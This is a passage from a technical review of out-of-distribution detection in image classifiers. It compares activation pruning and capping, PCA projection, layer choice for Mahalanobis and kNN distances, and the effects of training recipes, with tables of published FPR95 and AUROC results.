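Capping also limits the effect of an input that grows without bound, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. If the features are nonnegative, as they are after a ReLU, capping bounds the logits, so softmax confidence can no longer come arbitrarily close to 1. But capping also bounds the distance to the training features, as normalization does.

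### Pruning and rescaling

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes almost the opposite approach. Its method, ASH, keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It computes the percentile separately for each image, over that image's own activations, whereas ReAct uses one cap for all images. There are three versions:

- **ASH-P** leaves the remaining activations unchanged.
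- **ASH-B** replaces them all with one positive value.
- **ASH-S** enlarges them by a factor based on the sum of activations before pruning divided by the sum after it.

On ImageNet, the best versions were ASH-B with 65% of the activations removed and ASH-S with 90% removed.

The ratio in ASH-S is smaller for vectors with spikes. For example, (10, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3, 3) both sum to 13, but keeping only the largest coordinate of each gives ratios of 13/10 = 1.3 and 13/4 = 3.25. If OOD features have more spikes than ID features, ASH-S enlarges them less, which widens the gap between the two groups' energy scores.

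*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) tested pruning and scaling separately. With pruning alone, AUROC fell steadily as the pruning percentile rose. ASH, which combines the two, performed between pruning alone and scaling alone, so its benefit came from scaling.

Multiplying a whole vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so scaling has no effect on kNN distance or Mahalanobis++ when the features are normalized afterward. Only the pruning can then affect these detectors, and pruning is the part that made the logit-based score worse.

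*VRA* uses optimization to derive a better function than a simple cap. This function suppresses abnormally low and abnormally high activations and amplifies those in between. Because it treats coordinates differently depending on their size, it can change a vector's direction and so also affect distances computed on normalized features.

### Networks without a final ReLU

ASH transfers poorly to most modern networks. Across the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested, ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 90.7%, little better than chance. The table compares ASH-S with the energy score, with and without a ReAct cap.

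| Network | Energy | Energy with cap | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 47.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 99.6% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.1% | 99.5% | 80.0% |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21K | 35.5% | 30.9% | 77.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-21K | 27.2% | 26.7% | 95.3% |

ASH-S beat the plain energy score on only five of the 44 networks: all four ResNets and one ViT. On the SupCon ResNet-50, it beat every other detector tested, including Mahalanobis++.

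This is probably because ResNet features come after a ReLU and are never negative. A small value then means a feature is nearly absent, and the ratio of sums is at least 1. Transformers usually end with layer normalization instead, which produces both positive and negative features. ConvNeXt also ends with layer normalization, although it is a convolutional network.

Suppose a network produces the activations (3, 1, −1, −4). Pruning all but the highest value gives (3, 0, 0, 0), which removes −4, the value farthest from zero. The sum is −1 before pruning and 3 after, and the ratio of the two, −1/3, is not a useful measure of how concentrated the activations are.

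The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. For three ResNet-type networks, ASH averaged an FPR95 of 76.6%, compared with 79.2% for the maximum logit. For four transformers and a ConvNeXt, ASH averaged 90.7%, compared with 41.9% for the maximum logit.

Capping transfers better because it changes only the upper end of each coordinate's range. It lowered the energy score's FPR95 on 32 of the 44 ImageNet networks. The average gain was only 2 points, and 1 point on NINCO, so the 27-point gain on the original ResNet-50 was unusually large.

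Capping needs more than a final ReLU to work, since it failed badly on the three ordinary ResNets in the table. These networks classify 81% to 82% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75% for the ResNet-50 in the original ReAct tests. The architecture is nearly the same, so a different training recipe may explain the failure.

### Projection onto the main directions

Projection filtering removes whole directions of feature space instead of extreme values. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the training features vary most. If the columns of P are the leading directions and μ_0 is the overall mean, the filtered feature vector is

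φ̂(x) = P Pᵀ(φ(x) − μ_0) + μ_0

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) keep enough directions to preserve a fixed share of the variance, which they call global projection. Another version, class-predicted projection, uses the mean and main directions of the class the network predicts.

They tested both on VGG-13, a convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch, and on fine-tuned ViTs. The training data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that are wrongly accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds. Accepting an OOD input always counts as an error. The table shows how often filtering improved AUGRC. NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to nearby training features.

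| Score | CNN, global | CNN, class-predicted | ViT, global | ViT, class-predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 50 of 64 | 40 of 56 | 9 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| NNGuide | 63 of 96 | 18 of 96 | 14 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Energy | 47 of 96 | 54 of 96 | 28 of 32 | 21 of 32 |

On the CNNs, global projection improved Mahalanobis distance considerably. The projection removes low-variance directions, where the inverse covariance magnifies noise and estimation error. Mahalanobis distance was still not among the best detectors on these networks.

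On the ViTs, global projection made no statistically significant difference to Mahalanobis distance, and class-predicted projection made it much worse. A likely reason is that class-predicted projection keeps only the ways in which the predicted class normally varies, so an OOD image loses many of the features that distinguish it from that class.

Scores based on the discarded part of the features support this explanation. The residual score is the length of that part, and ViM adds it to the network's outputs as an extra logit. For ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, these two scores performed best on the OOD sets farthest from the training data. In Müller and Hein's study of ImageNet networks, ViM had an average FPR95 of 41.9%, 11 points better than the energy score.

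Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuned ViTs retain features from pretraining that aren't needed for the new classes. Removing these features improved the energy score slightly but consistently, perhaps because they add noise to the logits. For a distance detector, the same features can be the clearest sign that an image is unfamiliar.

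## Which layer should the distance be measured in?

The best layer depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. The penultimate layer is a reasonable default for detecting new classes in ordinary photographs, but artefacts, noise and changes in imaging conditions often stand out more at earlier layers. A detector can combine several layers, but weights tuned using one kind of OOD image often fail on other kinds.

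The first layers of an image network respond to edges, colors and simple textures. Deeper layers respond to object parts, and the last layers respond mostly to features that separate the training classes. A network can't restore information that an earlier layer has removed, so feature collapse can only get worse with depth. But early layers also keep much variation unrelated to familiarity, and their output is too large to use directly.

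### From a feature map to a vector

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of positions with several channels. For an image of the usual ImageNet size, the first stage of a ResNet-18 has 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, or 200,704 numbers. Their covariance matrix would have about 20 billion distinct entries.

Lee and colleagues therefore averaged each channel over the grid:

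v_j = (1 / HW) Σ_h Σ_w F_j(h, w)

Here F_j(h, w) is the activation of channel j at row h and column w, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. This average pooling leaves 64 numbers. A ResNet's penultimate features come from applying the same operation to its last feature map.

Average pooling discards positions and weakens the signal from small objects. If an artefact covers 5% of the grid and raises a channel by 2 there, the channel's average rises by only 0.1. A pooled early layer can therefore show that an image is unusually grainy or green, but it contains little information about the image's shapes.

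A vision transformer (ViT) computes one vector, called a token, for each patch of the image. Many ViTs add a class token that belongs to no patch, and compute the logits from its final value. A detector can use the class token or the average of all tokens. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) averages the tokens, which also works for transformers without a class token.

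### The 2018 curves and the weighted sum

Lee and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance after each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The distance often gave a higher AUROC in earlier blocks than in the final features, for example on LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and one type of adversarial image. ResNets showed a similar pattern.

Lee and colleagues' full method adds up the distances from all the blocks, each with its own weight:

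score(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ MD_ℓ(x)

Logistic regression fit the weights α_ℓ to best separate the ID and OOD validation images. A layer that doesn't help separate them gets a weight near zero.

The weights depend on the OOD images used to fit them, which is why the results fell so far when Lee and colleagues tuned on adversarial examples instead. Krumpl and colleagues fitted the weights for ResNets on several tasks, each time using a different OOD set. Early layers got the most weight for some sets of tissue images, middle layers for endoscopy and later layers for ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights.

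Published results for the weighted sum also disagree. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.8%, while Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report 61.3%. Different tuning is a likely reason.

### The return to the penultimate layer

Most later work avoids the weights by using one layer. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, left out the weighted sum when they compared their detector with Lee and colleagues' method, because the weights assume access to known OOD examples. Müller and Hein count Mahalanobis distance on penultimate-layer features among the most effective post-hoc methods at ImageNet scale.

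Contrastive training usually adds a projection head, a small network that turns the penultimate features into a shorter vector, and applies the training loss to that vector. Distance can then be measured either before or after the head. Sun and colleagues compared kNN distance in both places in a ResNet-50, where the penultimate layer has 2,048 features and the head's output has 128. The penultimate layer did better on all four OOD sets. They suggest that it preserves more information. The head can discard differences between images that are present in the penultimate features, but it can't add new ones.

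### Different artefacts, different layers

The most direct evidence against using a fixed layer comes from a chest X-ray study by Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then pasted artificial objects onto held-out scans and measured Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network, including each convolution, normalization and ReLU.

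Grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image were easiest to detect in earlier layers and poorly detected at the last hidden layer. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. When Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted layer weights to one of these artefacts, detection of the other got worse.

They repeated the test with real differences between patients. They labeled half of the frontal scans in CheXpert, a large X-ray collection, as showing or not showing a pacemaker or other device. One set of networks learned to recognize fluid around the lungs from scans without devices, and scans with pacemakers served as the OOD data. Another set learned the same task from men's scans, with women's scans as the OOD data. The table shows the average AUROC over five splits of the data.

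| Score | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG-16 | Sex, ResNet-18 | Sex, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| MD, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| MD, sum of all layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| MD, sum without last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| MD, best single layer | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

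Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than softmax confidence at the last hidden layer, but 15 to 20 points better at the best layer. The best-layer result is optimistic because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD scans to pick that layer from dozens of candidates.

The best layer was sometimes late in the network. Each network was divided into four branches at the points where it shrinks the feature map. For the ResNet-18, the deepest branch was best for pacemakers and the third branch was best for sex. For the VGG-16, the deepest branch was best for both. Moving back a few layers from the end can therefore help a great deal, even when the useful layers are still late in the network.

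These scans also differ from most OOD benchmarks because they don't show new classes. A patient with a pacemaker may or may not have fluid around the lungs, so the classifier's labels still apply. Predicting those labels didn't require the network to keep information about pacemakers in its last layer.

Guglielmo and Masana applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found a related difference between layers. Early layers were good at detecting CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, while the best layers for detecting new classes were usually late.

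Choosing the best hidden layer for each OOD set with knowledge of the answers gave an AUROC of 90.3% on near-OOD and 96.0% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the logits. Part of this advantage comes from also choosing the sign, because OOD images had higher energy than ID images at some layers and lower energy at others.

Without that knowledge, the advantage disappeared. Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies of all layers into one vector per image. kNN distance on these vectors scored 85.1% and 89.0%, both below the logits. Mahalanobis distance on the same vectors outperformed the logits on MNIST, SVHN and Textures, but its AUROC on Places365 was only 63.7%. Reducing each layer to a single energy discards most of its features, so these results are weak evidence against combining layers in general.

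### How much depends on the network

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers across seven families of vision model, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. It used confidence scores instead of distances. For CLIP models, the score is a softmax over the similarities between an image and the class names.

A single middle layer rarely did better than the last layer. Averaging scores from several layers helped smaller CLIP models but barely changed supervised ViTs. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, a selected combination of layers lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of the improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on the SUN scenes it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

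Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to layers that differ from one another but still tend to predict the same classes. Their test may also disadvantage supervised networks, because it passes middle-layer features through the final classification layer, whose weights were fitted only to the final features. A distance detector avoids this problem because it fits new means and a new covariance at each layer.

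Their method chooses layers without OOD images. For each combination of layers that includes the last one, it makes a histogram of the scores of unlabeled ID images and computes the histogram's entropy, which is low when the scores are concentrated in a few bins. It keeps the combination with the lowest entropy. But low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection, because a score that hardly varies between any images, ID or OOD, would also have low entropy.

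### Joining the features before measuring distance

Krumpl and colleagues combine the features themselves instead of the scores. Their detector, PRISM, uses only ID data:

1. Pool the output of several layers spread evenly over the network, such as the four stages of a ResNet.
2. L2-normalize the vector from each layer and join them into one long vector.
3. Find the 512 directions along which the joined training vectors vary most, and compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within them.
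4. Multiply this distance by the squared length of the part of the vector outside those directions.

Joining features from different layers differs from adding the layers' distances because the joint covariance matrix includes correlations between layers. Suppose two layers have one feature each, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Adding the two squared distances gives 8 for both (2, 2) and (2, −2). The squared joint Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for (2, 2) but 80 for (2, −2), because features with such a high correlation rarely differ this much.

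The table compares the AUROC of PRISM, detectors that use penultimate features, and the weighted sum, which Krumpl and colleagues tuned on OOD images. The industrial row averages four food-inspection tasks.

| ID data | MD | MD++ | Weighted sum of layers | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | 89.8% | 89.9% | 54.4% | 90.0% |
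| Tissue slides | 78.1% | 80.7% | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| Endoscopy | 73.7% | 71.7% | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| Brain scans | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Industrial | 95.3% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

PRISM averaged 93.9% across the natural, medical and industrial benchmarks, compared with 89.1% for MD++. Three quarters of the difference came from the medical images. The two were nearly equal on ImageNet. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, PRISM did worse than relative Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 68.8% against 75.5%. The weighted sum was excellent on medical images but close to chance on ImageNet.

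Without step 4, the average over the larger benchmarks was 92.2%, compared with 88.4% for MD++, so most of the improvement came from the distance on the joined features. But on medical images, the part outside the main directions was the better detector by itself, scoring 95.7% against 91.4% for the distance. The extra computation added less than 1% to the running time of a ResNet-50 in batches of at least 16 images.

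A smaller experiment by Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ray joined features from the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared them with features from the fourth stage alone. Both versions used center loss, a training penalty that pulls features toward their class mean.

| OOD data | Fourth stage | Second and fourth stages |
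|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Random noise | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Average | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The earlier stage helped detect house numbers (SVHN) and noise but not new classes, as one would expect if it mainly keeps texture. However, Ray compared single training runs, and the average AUROC of the joined version had a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five runs, almost as large as the gain. The final score also came from a small network that combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures and was trained on SVHN images, so the SVHN result doesn't show how well the distance works on an unknown kind of input.

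### Combining scores and counting false alarms

Distances from different layers need a common scale before a detector can combine them. Otherwise the layer whose distances vary most dominates the sum, which may be why leaving out a single layer helped so much in the X-ray study. Anthony and Kamnitsas standardized each distance by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation, then added the results within each branch. With the ResNet-18, the combined distance from the deepest branch detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 76.1%, slightly above the best single layer.

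Held-out ID images are safer for this step because distances on the training images are too small. Sjögren and Trygg use held-out images differently, converting a distance into its percentile among validation images' distances, which would also put distances from several layers on one scale.

Another option is to run a separate detector at each depth and reject an image if any of them flags it. If four detectors each reject 5% of ID images, together they reject up to 20%, or 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) if their errors are independent. Keeping the total at 5% requires stricter thresholds, so that each detector rejects only about 1.3%. With equal thresholds on standardized scores, this rule is the same as thresholding the maximum score over the layers.

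Suppose the standardized scores of four layers are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 on ID images. One kind of OOD image raises one layer's score by 3, and another raises all four scores by 1.5. The table shows the share of OOD images that each method rejects when it rejects 5% of ID images.

| Method | One layer raised by 3 | All four raised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The affected layer alone | 91% | 44% |
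| An unaffected layer alone | 5% | – |
| Sum of four layers | 44% | 91% |
| Maximum of four layers | 79% | 65% |

The sum is best when the evidence is spread over many layers, and the maximum is best when it appears in one layer that is not known in advance. In a real network the scores are correlated, so the any-alarm rule produces fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent. One can set the threshold without estimating the correlation by computing the maximum for each held-out ID image and taking the 95th percentile of these values.

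Anthony and Kamnitsas tested the any-alarm rule with one detector per branch on both X-ray tasks at once. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans rejected. Separate detectors reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a weighted sum and 67.6% for an equal sum without the last hidden layer. However, they searched for the four thresholds using the OOD scans, so 71.4% is an upper bound on the rule's accuracy with thresholds set on ID data alone.

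## How much depends on how the features were trained?

Training can matter as much as the choice of detector. In the study by Müller and Hein, the plain Mahalanobis distance had FPR95 values of 25.7%, 47.1% and 54.2% on three ViT-B models that were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and had almost the same accuracy. Normalization removes only part of this gap.

Finding the cause of such a gap is hard because networks downloaded from public collections usually differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of one setting, researchers must retrain the network with only that setting changed, and few studies do this at ImageNet scale.

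### Contrastive training

Cross-entropy training compares each image's features with the class weight vectors. Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) compares images with one another. The projection head turns the features of each image into a vector z_i of length 1, and the loss for that image is

L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p in P_i} log [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

P_i is the set of other images in the batch in the same class as image i, and a runs over all other images in the batch. τ is a temperature, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1. The products are cosine similarities because every vector has length 1.

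Suppose the batch contains one other image of the same class, at a cosine similarity of 0.9, and one image of another class, at 0.8. The loss is log(1 + e^−1), or 0.31. If the image of the other class is at 0.5 instead, the loss is 0.02. Training therefore pushes hardest on images of other classes that are already close. Over many batches, each class gathers into a compact region of the sphere, and the regions move apart.

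This arrangement suits distance detectors. The table shows the average FPR95 that Sun and colleagues measured with each loss, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| ID data and detector | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, kNN | 29.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet, kNN | 54.7% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet, Mahalanobis | 87.4% | 63.2% |

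The columns differ in more than the loss. On CIFAR-10, the SupCon network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and the cross-entropy network for 100, with a different learning-rate schedule. The SupCon network for ImageNet trained for 700 epochs and was more accurate than the cross-entropy network, at 79.1% against 75.1%. The Mahalanobis rows also compare raw features on the left with normalized ones on the right. Sun and colleagues retrained the networks themselves, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of longer training.

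The improvement also varies by OOD set. For kNN on ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 59.8% to 30.2% on the iNaturalist plants but rose from 10.9% to 15.6% on Textures. After SupCon training, kNN on the CIFAR-10 network still accepted 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set.

The Mahalanobis detector in the SupCon column is SSD+, the version of the 2021 method SSD that uses class labels. SSD trains with a contrastive loss and measures Mahalanobis distance on normalized features. CIDER, from 2023, keeps a prototype direction for each class and adds a dispersion loss that spreads the classes over the sphere. It uses kNN distance for detection. Both methods normalize at test time because their training also uses normalized vectors.

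A detector that does not account for this can fail completely. For example, MD had an FPR95 of 95.5% on the SupCon ResNet-50 tested by Müller and Hein, and normalization lowered it to 44.5%. Normalization helped RMD less, lowering its FPR95 from 90.2% to 63.7%.

Sun and colleagues explain the weakness of SSD+ on ImageNet by arguing that the Gaussian model becomes less plausible with 1,000 classes. But in Müller and Hein's test, MD++ was slightly better than kNN, at 44.5% against 47.0%. The two studies use different OOD sets and may fit the Gaussian differently, so the Gaussian model itself may not be the cause of SSD+'s weakness.

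SupCon does not help every detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 public ResNet-50 networks and averaged each network's AUROC over the detectors and eight OOD sets. The average was 79.0% for the SupCon network and 88.9% for a network with ordinary training. Many of those detectors use the logits or raw features, so a representation that improves kNN distance can still work poorly for detectors in general.

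### Pretraining on a larger collection

Fort and colleagues reported in 2021 that vision transformers and CLIP models with large-scale pretraining detect near-OOD images well, as Janiak and colleagues recount. They also found that a few example images of the outlier classes, or even just the class names, improved detection further. The same year, Ren and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did far better with their pretrained, fine-tuned ViT than with a network trained from scratch.

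The advantage also appeared on ImageNet. In *ViM* (2022), Mahalanobis distance was one of the two best detectors with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Its FPR95 averaged 19.5% over four OOD sets, compared with 53.3% with BiT, a convolutional network. On Textures, however, its FPR95 was higher with the ViT (25.2%) than with BiT (14.1%). The models differ in both architecture and pretraining, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

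Müller and Hein's study allows a closer comparison because it includes two versions of several architectures, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Each table cell lists the ImageNet-1K-only result first and the pretrained result second. The MD and MD++ columns give the average FPR95 over the five ImageNet OOD sets.

| Network | Accuracy | MD | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
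| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4%, 86.3% | 54.2%, 33.6% | 44.6%, 24.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 85.5%, 87.6% | 46.3%, 25.0% | 37.5%, 21.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1%, 86.7% | 51.5%, 39.8% | 46.7%, 32.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6%, 87.1% | 47.9%, 41.6% | 40.1%, 26.7% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 79.2%, 84.5% | 49.6%, 25.7% | 48.0%, 28.3% |

Detection is better with pretraining in all five pairs, by an average of 17 points when the features are normalized. The networks were downloaded, so other settings may also differ within a pair, but five consistent differences of this size are strong evidence that pretraining helps.

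Pretraining may make the test classes less unfamiliar, though. SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have learned those classes with their labels. Its features can then separate them from the ImageNet-1K classes without generalizing to anything new. The improvement also appears on NINCO, where the FPR95 of MD++ was 50.5% for the ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1K and 28.8% for the pretrained one. But with about 21,000 classes, ImageNet-21K may well include some of NINCO's 64 classes too. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet-1K to avoid this problem.

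Accuracy does not explain the differences between networks. Two transformers of the same size both have an accuracy of 85.8%, but with MD++, the ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the augreg recipe has an FPR95 of 23.9%, while the DeiT3-L trained on ImageNet-1K has one of 39.7%. An older ViT-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining reaches 27.5%, although its accuracy is only 81.8%. EVA02-L has the lowest FPR95, 17.7%, and is also the most accurate network in the study.

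The benefit of pretraining also depends on which distance the detector uses. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, larger-scale pretraining lowered kNN's average FPR95 from 47.5% to 37.0% for DeiT3, but only from 50.0% to 47.7% for a ViT. For EVA02, kNN's average FPR95 rose slightly, from 40.6% to 42.3%.

### A grid of 222 transformers

A set of ViTs that Steiner and colleagues released in 2022 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment at this scale. They trained two versions of ViT-B with every combination of two training collections, seven levels of augmentation, two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and two levels of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). They fine-tuned each network on ImageNet-1K at two learning rates. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 222 of these networks, along with 74 that others had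 fine-tuned from CLIP. All the distances used raw features, because this study predates MD++.

The training dataset mattered most. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the best networks had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO using Mahalanobis distance, while FPR95 using the maximum logit was roughly 45% to 60%. Detection performance tracked classification accuracy fairly closely for the maximum logit, regardless of pretraining, but not for Mahalanobis distance.

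The learning rate used in fine-tuning strongly affected how well Mahalanobis distance detected the simple synthetic images of the "unit tests". For most of the ViT-B/16 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 gave an FPR95 near 0% on these images. Fine-tuning at 0.03 never gave less than 30%, and often far more. The two versions of each checkpoint differ only in this rate, so it must be the cause. Accuracy did not predict which networks would fail, since some that did were among the most accurate in the study, at over 84%, while others with about 79% accuracy rejected nearly all the synthetic images.

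Müller and Hein's best recipe combines ImageNet-21K pretraining, the stronger weight decay and the lower learning rate. They suggest that weight decay gives the features a helpful structure during pretraining and that a low learning rate preserves it. MD++, their later method, normalizes the features and fixes many failures on synthetic images, so a high learning rate may do harm largely by making feature lengths irregular. Nobody appears to have tested this by rerunning the whole grid with normalized features.

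Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K improved Mahalanobis detection for every ImageNet-21K checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the best checkpoints reached about 40% on NINCO but accepted 40% to 90% of the synthetic images. Other researchers have warned that full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, but they describe harm to OOD generalization, the ability to classify known classes correctly under new conditions.

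Mahalanobis distance performed badly on the CLIP models in the study, often with an FPR95 above 90%, and the maximum logit worked better. CLIP training compares images with captions by cosine similarity, and Müller and Hein suspected that this produces features unsuited to the usual distances. Their 2025 results suggest the problem is less fundamental, because normalization greatly improved Mahalanobis distance on a CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned first on a larger labeled collection and then on ImageNet-1K.

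### Augmentation, mixup and label smoothing

Modern training recipes raise accuracy by making the task harder. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a picture made of 60% dog and 40% bird has a target of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "bird". CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target from the correct class and spreads it equally over all C classes, which leaves 1 − ε + ε/C for the correct class and ε/C for each other class.

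All three limit how far training pushes one logit above the others. With ordinary labels, a larger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001, so the loss is lowest when the lead is log(0.9001/0.0001), or 9.1, and rises beyond that. Training then puts less pressure on the network to produce long features for familiar images, which removes one of the differences that detectors use.

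Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. The effect they report is an average over all 21 detectors, not just the distance-based ones.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
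| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

AutoAugment and AugMix, which alter single images by, for instance, rotating them or changing their colors, slightly improved detection. Mixup raised accuracy by the same amount as AugMix but lowered the mean AUROC by almost 5 points. The last three rows are training recipes that combine many changes. None of the 56 networks was trained with label smoothing as the only change, so its effect remains an inference from the loss.

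Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe squeeze the features into a smaller space, make them sparser and narrow the range of the largest logit. ID and OOD images then overlap more. Outdated detector settings probably don't explain the losses in detection performance, because the researchers retuned the detectors for each network using OOD validation images.

Particular training recipes seem to harm detection, but accuracy itself is not the cause. The most accurate network in the table was the worst at detection, yet among networks at or above the baseline accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08. Below the baseline it was 0.38, mostly because of adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. When the alterations are strong, this training lowers both accuracy and AUROC.

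Distance detectors should depend less on classification accuracy than softmax confidence (MSP) does. On average over the 56 networks, MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but its AUROC for misclassified ID images was only 67.7%. For kNN, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of ID images classified correctly and incorrectly. If nothing else changed, raising accuracy by 5 points would therefore add about 1.2 points to the overall AUROC of MSP and 0.3 to that of kNN.

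The study also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explains. The kind of OOD data explained 34% and the choice of detector by itself 7%. The interaction between network and detector explained 21%, so the ranking of detectors often changes from one recipe to the next. SCALE, the method that only rescales activations, had the best average rank but varied widely between networks. For networks trained with advanced recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend kNN, RMD and GRAM because these detectors vary less. GRAM compares feature correlations at several layers with those of the training images.

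This result may explain why the energy score and ReAct failed on the ordinary ResNets in Müller and Hein's study. Their ResNet-50 is probably the TorchVision 2 network, since both have an accuracy of 80.9%. If so, kNN may have a higher FPR95 on it (67.8%) than on the SupCon ResNet-50 (47.0%) mainly because the heavily regularized training recipe hurts detection, rather than because a contrastive loss improves it.

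In the transformer grid, by contrast, stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and NINCO detection for ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K, with the maximum logit as well as with Mahalanobis distance. Transformers may need more augmentation than ResNets when training data is limited. The grid varies all the augmentations together, from none to strong, so it cannot show whether mixup has the same effect on a ViT as on a ResNet-50.

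### Neural collapse

Long training with cross-entropy tends to make the features of each class more compact, even without a contrastive loss. Neural collapse is the limit of this process. *MahaVar* describes four parts of it:

1. The within-class covariance S shrinks toward zero, so all training images of a class end up at the class mean.
2. The class means end up at equal distances from the overall mean and equal angles from one another. For C classes, the cosine between any two of these directions is −1/(C − 1).
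3. Each class weight vector w_c points in the same direction as its centered class mean.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, which is an angle of 120 degrees. With ten classes the angle is 96 degrees, and with 1,000 it is just over 90. This arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes, so a ViT-B with 768 features cannot achieve it exactly for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

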